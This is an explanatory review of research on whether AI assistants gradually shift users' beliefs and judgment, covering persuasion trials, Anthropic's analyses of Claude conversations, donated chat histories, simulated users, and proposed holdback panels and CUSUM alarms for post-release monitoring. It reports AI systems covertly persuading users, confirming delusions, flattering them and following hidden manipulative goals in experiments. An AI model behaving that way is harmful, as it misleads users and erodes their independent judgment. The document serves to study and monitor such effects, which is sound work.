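*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. Users in Velez and colleagues' covert group were slightly more likely than others to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they used it just as much during the study. Over a longer period, a heavy-handed assistant might lose both influence and users.

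Trust could instead make *d* grow over the months, if people accept more from an assistant they trust. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people saw a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it with each session.

The model also leaves out what Ana hears about restaurants from colleagues, customers and the news. If the assistant pushes her estimate up by 0.5 points a week and these sources push it down by 0.3, the net weekly shift is 0.2 points. With *r* at 0.8, the limit falls from 2.5 points to 1. Follow-up studies already include some of this influence, because participants go back to their normal lives before the final survey. Part of what looks like forgetting may therefore be the effect of opposing views they heard from other people.

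Repeating the same slant could weaken or strengthen its effect. An argument adds less when someone has heard it before, so *d* should fall. But repetition may also keep the argument fresh, which would raise *r*. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports an experiment with 300 rounds. In each round, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed about a third of the answers the AI disagreed with, and their own judgments became more biased. This shows that repeated exposure to one slant can change a simple perceptual judgment, but political opinions may behave differently.

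Researchers could measure the effect of repetition directly by randomly assigning people to hear a case once, four times or twelve times, then questioning everyone a month after their last conversation. Spreading the sessions over different periods would also show whether timing matters. None of the studies here has done this.

### Telling harmful persuasion from justified change

Persuasion can improve a person's judgment. If Ana's assistant showed her reliable figures on how many restaurants survive, she should have changed her estimate.

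Accuracy is the best guide where a belief has a checkable answer. If 52% of similar restaurants turn out to survive, Ana's error has fallen from 12 points to 3. For political opinions, researchers can check the claims that led to the change. But as Waldron reports, David Rand, a senior author of both the election experiments and *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, points out that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. Researchers should therefore also look for important facts the assistant omitted.

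The direction in which people's views shift helps show whether they are responding to evidence or only to advocacy. Researchers can randomly assign which side the chatbot argues for. If it moves people equally far in either direction on a factual question, it must be moving one group away from the truth. Researchers can also compare people who started with different views. Good evidence on a factual question should usually bring them closer together, so if they move further apart, the assistant may be reinforcing what each of them already believed.

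It is harder to judge whether people are aware of the influence. Teng and colleagues inferred that people had not noticed the chatbot's influence because they rated it as no more convincing than the neutral one. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a view and still find it unconvincing, so it would be better to ask people directly what they noticed. Researchers could then explain what the chatbot had been trying to do and ask for the person's opinion again, since a view they still hold after the explanation is more plausibly their own.

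Whether people knew they were being persuaded is not enough to judge whether the persuasion was harmful. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but some still heard false claims. And people hold many well-founded beliefs without remembering where they learned them. Accuracy should therefore count for more than awareness when a belief can be checked. When it can't, hidden influence is more concerning, because the person had no chance to allow for it.

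These checks give different results for the studies here. The chatbot in Rani and colleagues' news study argued openly for the correct answer and made people more accurate while they used it, so the immediate change was justified. The biased writing assistant pushed people towards a side the researchers had chosen, and most didn't realise it. That makes the change suspect even if some suggestions contained good arguments.

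### Small shifts across many users

Most of these experiments used an AI instructed to favour one side. Everyday assistants usually have no such aim, and there is a reasonable case that they cause little net change in opinion.

Politics seldom comes up in conversations with AI assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up less than 6%.

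Assistants also tend to shift towards the user's opinion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied 266 people who either read a statement on a controversial topic or debated it with a chatbot. The people hardly changed their opinions, while the chatbot moved substantially towards theirs. An assistant that adapts to each user will push different users in different directions, so its effects will partly cancel out when averaged across users.

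However, a small average change can hide a lot of drift. If half of an assistant's users move five points to the left and half move five points to the right, the average stays the same even though every user has moved. Studies should therefore report how far individuals moved as well as the average. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people more certain of their views, but the trial covered personal matters, not politics.

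The main reply is that a slant shared by all users doesn't cancel out. If 50 million voters used the same assistant and it raised support for a proposal by one percentage point, the proposal would gain 500,000 supporters, though no single user would notice anything unusual. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, although their estimate of a one-point effect on support was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

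This reply holds only if the slant is the same for most people. If competing assistants lean in different directions, some of their effects will cancel out. An accidental slant is also likely to have a weaker effect than a deliberate instruction to persuade, though it could affect many topics at once. If the shared slant is towards accurate information, the public will be better informed.

A shift this small is very hard to detect in users. Velez and colleagues had final answers from 2,566 people and six earlier measurements of each person's opinion, and their result only just reached statistical significance. They would have needed more than 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect at the usual 5% level. A slant in the assistant's replies to repeated prompts is much easier to look for.

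## What conversation logs and simulated users show

Companies that provide AI assistants hold records of millions of conversations, far more than any experiment could collect. These logs show what people delegate to an assistant and how it responds. In a small share of conversations, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made personal decisions for someone. One small study suggests that individual users ask for more judgments and decisions over the years. But logs don't show how well people judge without the assistant.

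### Studying chats that no one reads

People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so it would be intrusive for staff to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe a system at Anthropic in which AI models do the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
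3. The system discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and totals. If thousands of loan officers used the assistant as Ana does, an analyst might learn that 0.2% of conversations involved drafting credit assessments, but would not see Ana's conversations.

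Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it categorized them with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. They can't guarantee privacy mathematically, though, because the descriptions are free text. Discarding small groups may also hide harmful patterns that affect only a few people.

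### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The table gives Anthropic's reported rates of severe cases.

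| Type | What could happen | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion | The AI's moral judgments replace the user's | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

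These rates cover conversations that could plausibly distort someone's judgment, whether or not they did. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

To find the cases, a small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for code. A stronger model then used written criteria to rate the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". Sharma and colleagues compared the stronger model's ratings with a person's on 50 other conversations. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of them and were within one level in 96%.

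That test is too small to confirm rates this low. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would raise 50 false alarms in every 100,000 conversations. The study found 76 severe cases of reality distortion per 100,000, so most of them would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations would be very unlikely to reveal such a low error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

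The differences between topics are more informative than the exact rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In cases of reality distortion, the AI mostly endorsed what the user already believed and seldom made up new claims. Users built on each confirmation, and the claims usually escalated during the conversation. This resembles the loop that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose, but within a single conversation. In cases of value or action distortion, users typically asked for a verdict or a ready-made message and accepted it, without the same escalation.

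Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Strong emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it for daily life in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as an authority to obey in 1 in 3,900. Conversations with more severe amplifying factors generally had more potential for distortion. Part of this link could come from the method, because the same model rated both the factors and the distortion potential from the same text, and may have rated dramatic conversations high on both.

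None of this measures drift directly. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not observe how a person changed gradually over time. They also count a loss of skill only if it stops people from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values, so Ana's lower score on old loan files might not qualify.

### Ratings in the moment and after acting

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

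The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on the conversation. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Conversations like these got fewer thumbs up than average. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

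The ratings don't quite show that people like this kind of help at first and regret it later, because the two sets come from different conversations and, no doubt, mostly from different people. Regret was also one of the signs the model used to identify harmful actions, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Ratings also fell for value judgments, but Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed example to test that classifier on.

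The result for false beliefs is more useful for studying drift. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so a provider that relied on user ratings would miss these cases.

Ratings like these could also teach future models to distort judgment, if developers train them to produce what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and picked the reply with the highest score. This barely changed the share of distorting replies, so the scores were less worrying than the raw ratings, but they didn't discourage distortion either.

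### Why the rate rose

Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The finding covers only rated conversations because Anthropic keeps others for a limited time.

Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **Different topics.** People discussed relationships, health and other high-risk topics more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those topics.
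- **New models.** The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months instead of all at once.
- **More openness.** Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles or ask for advice.
- **Different raters.** More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating their conversations.
- **Fewer complaints about other things.** As models improve, people have fewer basic failures to report.

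The last explanation is that conversations with potential for distortion could make up a larger share of rated conversations even if their number stayed the same. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 300 have potential for distortion and 4,000 are complaints about basic failures. If better models halve the complaints, 8,000 rated conversations remain, and the same 300 make up 3.75% of the total instead of 3%.

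Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Greater sycophancy seems unlikely to be the main one, since Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic with each generation.

### How a changing mix of users can look like drift

An average can also rise because new users differ from existing ones. Suppose an assistant starts the year with 900 people who use it for work and 100 who use it for personal advice, and everyone has the same number of conversations. The potential for distortion appears in 1% of work users' conversations and 10% of advice users' conversations. If 500 more advice users join during the year and neither group's rate changes, the average rises from 1.9% to 4.6%.

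| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Work users (1% of conversations) | 900 | 900 |
| Advice users (10% of conversations) | 100 | 600 |
| Average rate | 1.9% | 4.6% |

The average more than doubles even though no user has changed. If the provider followed the original 1,000 users, it would find the same 1.9% in December.

New users can also hide real change. If the rate among the original users doubled to 3.8% while 2,100 new work users joined at 1%, the average would stay at 1.9%.

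*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found this pattern in real data. Over six months in 2024, users as a whole wrote longer sentences and gave the assistant more complex tasks, largely because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The study also followed 11,905 individual users, whose habits hardly changed. A typical user's sentences became only 6% to 10% longer, while the changes across the whole population were about three times as large.

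This is weak evidence against drift in judgment, because sentence length and type of task are poor measures of how well people judge. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the averages.

### Following the same people for years

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tracked behaviour closer to judgment in 140,834 messages from 52 people who shared their ChatGPT or Claude histories, some dating back to December 2022. An AI model identified messages about subjective personal questions, then separated requests for an answer ("What should my fitness goals be?") from requests for help with thinking ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). The researchers call the first kind "oracle" use.

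To rule out a changing mix of users as the explanation, they compared each person's messages only with that person's other messages. Among messages about personal questions, the odds of an oracle request rose by 40% a year, with a plausible range of 20% to 63%. At that rate, someone who made oracle requests in half of these messages would make them in about 58% a year later.

Oracle requests did not grow significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. But people sent the AI about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled.

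This is some of the best evidence so far of gradual change in how individuals delegate, but it doesn't show that using the assistant caused the change. The models of 2026 are far better than those of 2022, so it may have become more sensible to ask them for a decision. No one tested whether these people had become worse at deciding alone.

Many of them had not noticed how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common type of request, and they tended to underestimate their oracle use. Some may have understood the categories differently from the model, but 92% later agreed that the report was accurate. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like.

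Logs can show causes when researchers assign assistants at random. Cheng and colleagues also classified messages from a three-week trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the one that challenged people, compared with 4.4% to the neutral one. The chatbots' behaviour affected what people asked for, but the gap did not grow during the trial, so there is no sign from it that the effect builds up.

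### What logs leave out

Even a complete record of Ana's conversations would omit most of what the bank needs to know:

- **Her unassisted ability.** Her six-point drop appeared only in tests without the assistant. If her questions became shorter and less searching during the year, she might have lost skill or just become efficient.
- **Beliefs she never typed.** Her view of restaurants could change without her ever mentioning it.
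- **Life outside the chat.** The log doesn't show whether she phoned an applicant's suppliers before accepting a draft, or what happened to the loan. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.
- **Other assistants.** If Ana moved half her work to a competitor's product, the first company would see her use fall by half and might conclude that she had become less dependent.

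A provider could fill some of these gaps by testing a panel of users who consent to it.

### Inferring psychological traits from text

Some researchers hope to use logs to estimate how people would score on a psychological questionnaire, based on their writing. A model might estimate Ana's self-confidence from a month of her messages, without her answering any questions. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a starting point for measuring long-term effects, but warn that such scores are at best weak approximations that apply only in a particular context.

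A score may not measure what it is supposed to, which is a problem of construct validity. People don't put everything they feel into words, so someone who sends no anxious messages may still be anxious. Many questionnaires and behavioural markers also come from research in Western countries and may not suit people elsewhere.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of users are in distress in both January and December, but the share of them who mention it to the assistant rises from 20% to 40%. Distress in the logs would double, from 2% of users to 4%, even though the share of users in distress hadn't changed. Sharma and colleagues saw their measure of vulnerability rise but couldn't tell whether users had more troubles or had become more open about them.

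A model that can distinguish confident people from unconfident ones by their text may still fail to detect a change in one person's confidence. Before using text scores to study drift, researchers should give the same people a questionnaire on two dates and check that changes in the scores match changes in the answers. To study drift in judgment, they should also check the scores against tests that people take without AI assistance.

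### Donated chat histories

Outside researchers usually can't see a provider's logs, but users can donate their own. Article 15(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how participants used this right to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on chat histories collected from 300 users, who also answered a survey about their habits and background.

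A donated history can go back to a person's first conversation, before any study began. It avoids some of the problems of asking people to remember how they used AI, though they may have deleted conversations. Researchers can also invite donors to take an unassisted test, if they can still match each history to a person. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates donated their histories, but the researchers kept no record of which student gave which history. This protected the students but ruled out later comparison with their exam results.

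As a compromise, Cheng and colleagues used a website that sent each donor's chat history to an AI model for classification and did not store the text. Donors then received a file of labels and dates, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it. But no one can later check the labels against the conversations or look for something new in them.

The bigger problem is that many people don't donate their histories, and those with embarrassing or troubling conversations seem especially likely to refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study with 2,884 participants, of whom 767 finished and donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers contacted those donors again, they received histories from 425, or 15% of the original participants.

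Researchers can use public collections of chats without recruiting donors, but these collections are no more representative than donated chats. WildChat, a widely used collection, contains conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that these people most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot. WildChat also identifies them only by a scrambled internet address, which makes it hard to follow anyone for long.

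### Simulated users

Researchers can also have an AI model play a user and talk to an assistant. This lets them study conversations that would be unethical to try on people, such as months of an assistant agreeing with someone's delusions. They can also repeat the simulated conversations after each update to see whether the assistant has become more likely to flatter users or push a view.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested assistants on 2,400 scripted conversation histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions. People wrote 40% of the histories and an AI model wrote the rest. A schedule determined when the user would keep a belief, contradict an earlier statement or change their mind because of new evidence. Other sessions gave the user no new evidence and tested whether the assistant would nudge them towards a different view. Assistants that adapted most to the user were poor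 at resisting drift, while those that kept closest to the facts tended to miss justified changes of mind.

These results describe only the assistants, because the simulated user's beliefs changed when the script required it. The test can't show how often real people would change theirs. Letting a model play the user without a script would not solve this, because its reactions would reflect its training. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated users become unrealistic over long periods, can fall into stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that are absent from their training data. If a simulated loan officer became overconfident after a year of flattery, researchers would have a reason to test real officers, but no evidence that their judgment drifts.

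## Monitoring for drift after an assistant is released

To find out whether an assistant is changing people's judgment, a developer has to keep testing real users without it. Methods for this already exist. Google published a way to measure learned changes in its users in 2015, and quality-control engineers use a simple running total to catch slow changes. Google DeepMind's published test for manipulation, however, measures people's beliefs after only one conversation. EU law recognises harm that builds up over time, but neither its ban on manipulation nor its code of practice requires developers to test the same users repeatedly.

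### Setting up a panel

Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant plans to release a new version in March. It could monitor the effect on users' judgment in six steps:

1. In January, invite a random sample of users to join a paid two-year panel. Tell them that the company will test their judgment, that they may get a different version of the assistant from other people, and that they can leave at any time.
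2. In February, give everyone two warm-up tests and then a baseline test, all without AI.
3. In March, give a random half of the panel the new version and keep the other half on the old one.
4. Every three months, give each person 20 new questions to answer without AI. Ask how likely each answer is to be right, and ask for a guess at the total score.
5. In the same session, ask for opinions on a few topics where the company suspects that the new version has a slant.
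6. Combine the results with a summary of how each person has used the assistant.

Panel members do different jobs, so no single test will suit them all. Everyone could judge some general items, such as whether a news claim is true, and people in common jobs could get a second set from their own field, such as loan files for Ana. Trattner points out that a test without AI must also specify whether people can use an ordinary search engine, because judging a claim from memory and judging it with sources are different abilities.

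Many members will have used AI the day before the test, and suddenly working without it could affect their scores. To check for this, the company could pay a random fifth of each group to stop using AI for the three days before the test, then compare their scores with those of the rest of their group.

Under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, a panel with 2,600 people in each half could detect a difference in accuracy of about 1.2 points each quarter. If 30% of the participants dropped out, the smallest detectable difference would rise to 1.4 points.

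To choose the belief topics, the company can send both versions the same prompts many times and look for subjects where their answers differ. It should also include some topics where the answers are the same. If the two groups' opinions also diverge on those, something other than the assistant's slant is causing it, such as different kinds of people leaving each group. Some questions should have checkable answers, such as what share of new restaurants survive three years.

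Asking panel members about a topic can itself change their judgment, because someone who has just answered a question about restaurants may then ask the assistant about them. The company can limit this by asking each member about only a few topics each time. Even then, the panel would probably miss an effect as small as the one in the eight-week trial of covert persuasion.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that researchers also use established questionnaires, including scales for how competent people believe they are and for over-reliance on technology. These would let researchers compare the panel's results with other research, but they have the same weaknesses as all self-ratings.

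Test scores can be linked to usage records without anyone reading conversations. The company could calculate a few figures for each person, such as days of use and the share of requests for finished answers, and send them to an outside research team under a code number. That team would hold the test scores, and the company would never see how an individual performed. The team would publish only averages, for groups large enough that no one could be identified.

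### How Google measured what its users had learned

The half of the panel that stays on the old version is a holdback group. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google uses similar groups to study advertising. Showing more ads on a search page might raise revenue at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them.

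While two groups see different pages, the difference in their clicks combines the immediate effect of the page with the usually much smaller effect of what people have learned. Seasons and other updates also change the immediate effect, often by enough to hide the learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistics, so they changed the experiment. The table shows their design as it would apply to an assistant.

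| Period | Group 1 | Group 2 | What a difference between the groups means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Old version | Old version | The groups were not alike to begin with |
| About three months | Old version | New version | The immediate effect and learning combined |
| After | Old version | Old version | Users have learned something that persists |

In the last period, both groups get the same thing, so any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience.

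Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that these results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short test might have favoured more ads. They note that the short-term effect doesn't always predict the final one. A company that tests an assistant for two weeks and looks at ratings and use could also mistake a short-term effect for a lasting one.

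Everyone takes an unassisted test under the same conditions, as in Google's last period, so the company can measure the panel's skill and overestimation while half its members still have the new version. Habits are harder to measure because how often people ask the assistant for a verdict depends partly on how the assistant behaves. The company would have to give both groups the same version for a few weeks and see whether they still used it differently.

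This step is harder if the assistant has a memory, because after three months the new version may have stored different notes about Ana than the old one would have. The two groups would then get different answers even from identical software, and part of the remaining difference would come from the assistant rather than the users. The company would have to switch memory off for the last period.

This design gives no result until the study is over. To follow changes as they happened, Hohnhold and colleagues also showed the changed page each day to a new random sample of browsers that normally got the standard one. They compared these with browsers that had been getting the changed page for months. Both groups saw the same page that day, so the difference reflected what they had been shown before. A company could likewise give its new version to a random sample of users for a day. However,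 people might react to an unfamiliar style, which would look like a difference in habits.

When Hohnhold and colleagues plotted ten such changes, users' willingness to click on ads moved quickly at first and then leveled off. If drift followed a similar curve, early results could predict its final size. Suppose the new version's users are 1 point behind after three months and 1.5 points behind after six. The second quarter added half as much as the first, and if that pattern continued, the gap would level off at 2 points. But early trends can mislead, as they would have for the Chinese students' exam scores.

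Google also built models that predict long-run effects from quick measurements. A developer might hope to do the same for an assistant, for instance by showing that its rate of agreeing with false statements predicts how much its users' calibration worsens. That would take many holdback studies. Each of Google's took about three months, and Hohnhold and colleagues note that they had few data points, even at Google.

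Because a holdback group also uses an assistant, comparing it with other users can't detect drift that both versions cause equally. If each version lowers unassisted accuracy by five points a year, the comparison will show no difference. To measure this shared drift, the company needs people who aren't using an assistant. It could pay a random group to stop for a while or follow people who haven't started.

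### When users switch assistants

Google could control what its users saw on its own search page, but a company that releases an assistant can't stop its users from also using a competitor's. People in the holdback group have a good reason to try one, because their own version is getting old.

Suppose the new version lowers unassisted accuracy by three points relative to the old one. If 30% of the holdback group switch to a rival product with the same effect, their scores also fall by three points. The holdback group's average then drops by 0.9 points, and the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. People given the new version may also do some of their work with a rival, which changes their exposure to it.

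As with other kinds of dropout, the company should keep inviting everyone it originally assigned, including people who have left, by email rather than through the app, and compare the groups as assigned. The comparison will understate the effect of the new version in this example, but it will be a fair estimate of the effect of being offered it.

The panel can also record members' use of other assistants. Members could donate their chat histories from other services or install a browser extension that counts visits to AI sites, like the one used in the trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop. Neither method would capture all use, since people also use AI on work computers and inside other programs.

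Holding back a single feature instead of a whole model would help, because a year-old model may be so far behind that few people would keep using it. The company could give everyone the latest model but randomly vary whether it remembers past conversations, or whether it asks for the user's own view before answering. Fewer people would leave, and a difference between the groups would point to a specific cause.

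A university or regulator could avoid most of the problem by recruiting from the general population and following people whichever assistant they use. It couldn't randomly assign people to versions unless the companies cooperated, but it could keep following someone like Ana after her bank changed supplier. The first supplier would see only that her account had become inactive.

### An alarm that adds up small changes

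If a thirteenth of the panel takes its quarterly test each week, every weekly result will come from 200 people in each half. Under the same assumptions as before, the gap between the halves will vary by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A real loss of less than a point would be too small to detect in any single week.

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, catches small losses by adding them up:

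$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

Here *z* is the week's gap, measured in standard deviations. It is positive when people on the new version have lost more accuracy since their baseline than people on the old one. *S* is the running total, which starts at zero and can't go below it. Subtracting the allowance *k* each week keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit, *h*.

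Suppose *k* is 0.25 and the first four gaps are 0.6, −0.8, 1.2 and 0.4. The total rises to 0.35, returns to zero, then rises to 0.95 and 1.10. Good weeks offset a few bad ones, but a run of slightly bad weeks keeps raising the total.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting *k* at half the shift one wants to catch, so *k* should be 0.25 for a steady shift of 0.5 standard deviations. If the gap were exactly 0.5 every week, the total would rise by 0.25 a week and reach a limit of 5 after 20 weeks.

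Real gaps vary, which shortens the average wait slightly, to about 17 weeks, because chance can push the total up freely but can't push it below zero. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of a real change. The table uses figures published by SAS, a statistical software company.

| Limit *h* | Average weeks to catch a shift of 0.5 | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
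| 4 | 13 | 77 |
| 5 | 17 | 142 |
| 6 | 21 | 251 |
| 8 | 29 | 737 |

(For limits of 5 and 6, the figures come from SAS's rows for *k* = 0.5 and a shift 0.25 larger, because only the difference between the shift and *k* matters.)

The more familiar kind of control chart sounds an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations from normal. According to the textbook chapter, this chart would need an average of 155 samples to detect the same shift, which would take three years for this panel.

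In the panel, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is a loss of about 0.8 points. Drift would probably be gradual, so the alarm would take longer to sound than it would for a sudden shift. Suppose people on the new version fall behind by another 0.03 points each week, or 1.6 points a year. Ignoring luck, the total would start to rise after about 12 weeks and reach 5 in week 35, when the loss would be about one point. If they fell behind by six points a year, the size of Ana's drop, the alarm would sound after about 15 weeks, with less than two points lost. A steady loss smaller than *k*, which is about 0.4 points here, would not build up in the total and could go unnoticed for years.

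### False alarms

With a limit of 5, a single alarm gives a false warning about once every 142 weeks, or nearly three years. But a company would want separate alarms for accuracy, overestimation, calibration and each of the belief topics. With 20 independent alarms, it would get a false warning about every seven weeks, and staff would soon start ignoring them. Raising the limit to 8 would increase the time between false warnings to about 37 weeks, but the average time to detect a real shift would grow from 17 weeks to 29.

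These averages assume that chance variation in one week is unrelated to chance variation in the next. That assumption fails for a panel because the same people are tested every quarter. If those on the new version happened to do unusually well on the baseline test, they will seem to have declined in every later one. The company can measure how much this matters by randomly splitting people on the same version into two groups, running the alarm on them and counting the false alarms.

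Other kinds of noise, such as an unusually hard set of questions, matter less because they should affect both groups about equally.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the company should write down what it will do before it sees any results. The investigation could go like this:

1. Look for faults in the data. One group may have lost more of its weaker members, or may be using AI secretly during the tests.
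2. Repeat the comparison with fresh questions and a reserve group of panel members whose scores did not contribute to the alarm.
3. If the loss is still there, look for the cause. Compare saved replies from the two versions, and check whether the loss is larger among people who mostly ask for finished answers.
4. Change the suspected feature for a random half of the affected users and see whether their unassisted scores recover.

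The running total also shows roughly how large the change is and when it began. To estimate the size, the textbook chapter's method divides the total by the number of weeks since it was last zero, then adds *k*. If the total reaches 5.2 after 16 weeks, the estimated shift is 0.25 + 5.2/16, or about 0.58 standard deviations, which is 0.9 points in the panel. This estimate tends to be too high, because alarms are more likely when chance has added to a real loss.

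The right response depends on what people have lost and what they still need. A one-point fall in unassisted accuracy may be acceptable if assisted work gets much better, but it matters more for people like Ana if the bank relies on them to catch the assistant's mistakes. A fall in calibration might call for clearer statements of uncertainty, while a slanted belief might call for correcting the assistant's answers and notifying the people who received them.

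One possible remedy for lost skill, taken from Trattner's proposed trial, is an assistant that shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgment before revealing its own verdict. It is not yet known whether this helps people later, so the company should test it on part of the panel before giving it to everyone.

After a fix, the company can restart the running total at half the limit instead of at zero, so the alarm sounds sooner if the fix has failed. In the textbook chapter's example, which uses a larger shift, this reduced the average wait for an alarm from 10.4 samples to 6.4 and made false alarms only slightly more frequent.

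The company should also set the alarm to detect improvement. If people on the new version are getting better at working alone, it would be useful to know which feature is responsible before someone removes it.

### What developers measure now

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead relies on facts and sound reasons that the person can examine.

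The evaluation consisted of nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Each study had the same steps:

1. People rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100.
2. Some discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of advocating one side. For one group, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. For another, they gave it the goal but no such instruction, and told it not to deceive.
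3. A comparison group had no AI and turned over information cards that also favoured one side.
4. Everyone rated their belief again, then decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money.

This comparison is demanding because the cards were slanted too, so it measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not the whole effect of being persuaded. The commitments also matter, since people can report a new opinion without being willing to act on it.

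The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. Results varied by topic and country, so a reassuring result on health in the UK might not hold for finance in India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A company that only counted manipulative replies in its logs could therefore misjudge the effect on users.

People gave their final answers right after a single conversation, so the evaluation can't show whether a change lasts, or whether a weaker influence, repeated over months, adds up to a larger change. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could become large ones for society. Their method could be extended to test for lasting and cumulative changes by bringing the same people back for several conversations and questioning them a month after the last one.

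Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also mentioned manipulation or related ideas in documents such as model cards, according to Akbulut and colleagues. A model card can describe how a model behaved in tests before its release, but companies tend to publish the card alongside the new model, too early to cover what happens to people who use it for a year.

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations did cover use after release, but it assessed each conversation separately and did not test the users.

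The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributed to *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. The study followed up with participants a month after one conversation but did not test the effects of continued conversations.

Some experiments follow people through repeated use. Mitchell and colleagues describe a four-week randomized trial in which people talked to a ChatGPT model, but it measured loneliness and socialising, not judgment. They argue that safety research has concentrated on risks visible at one point in time and should also track how people change.

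### What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some kinds of manipulation. The wording in force, as given in an annotated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

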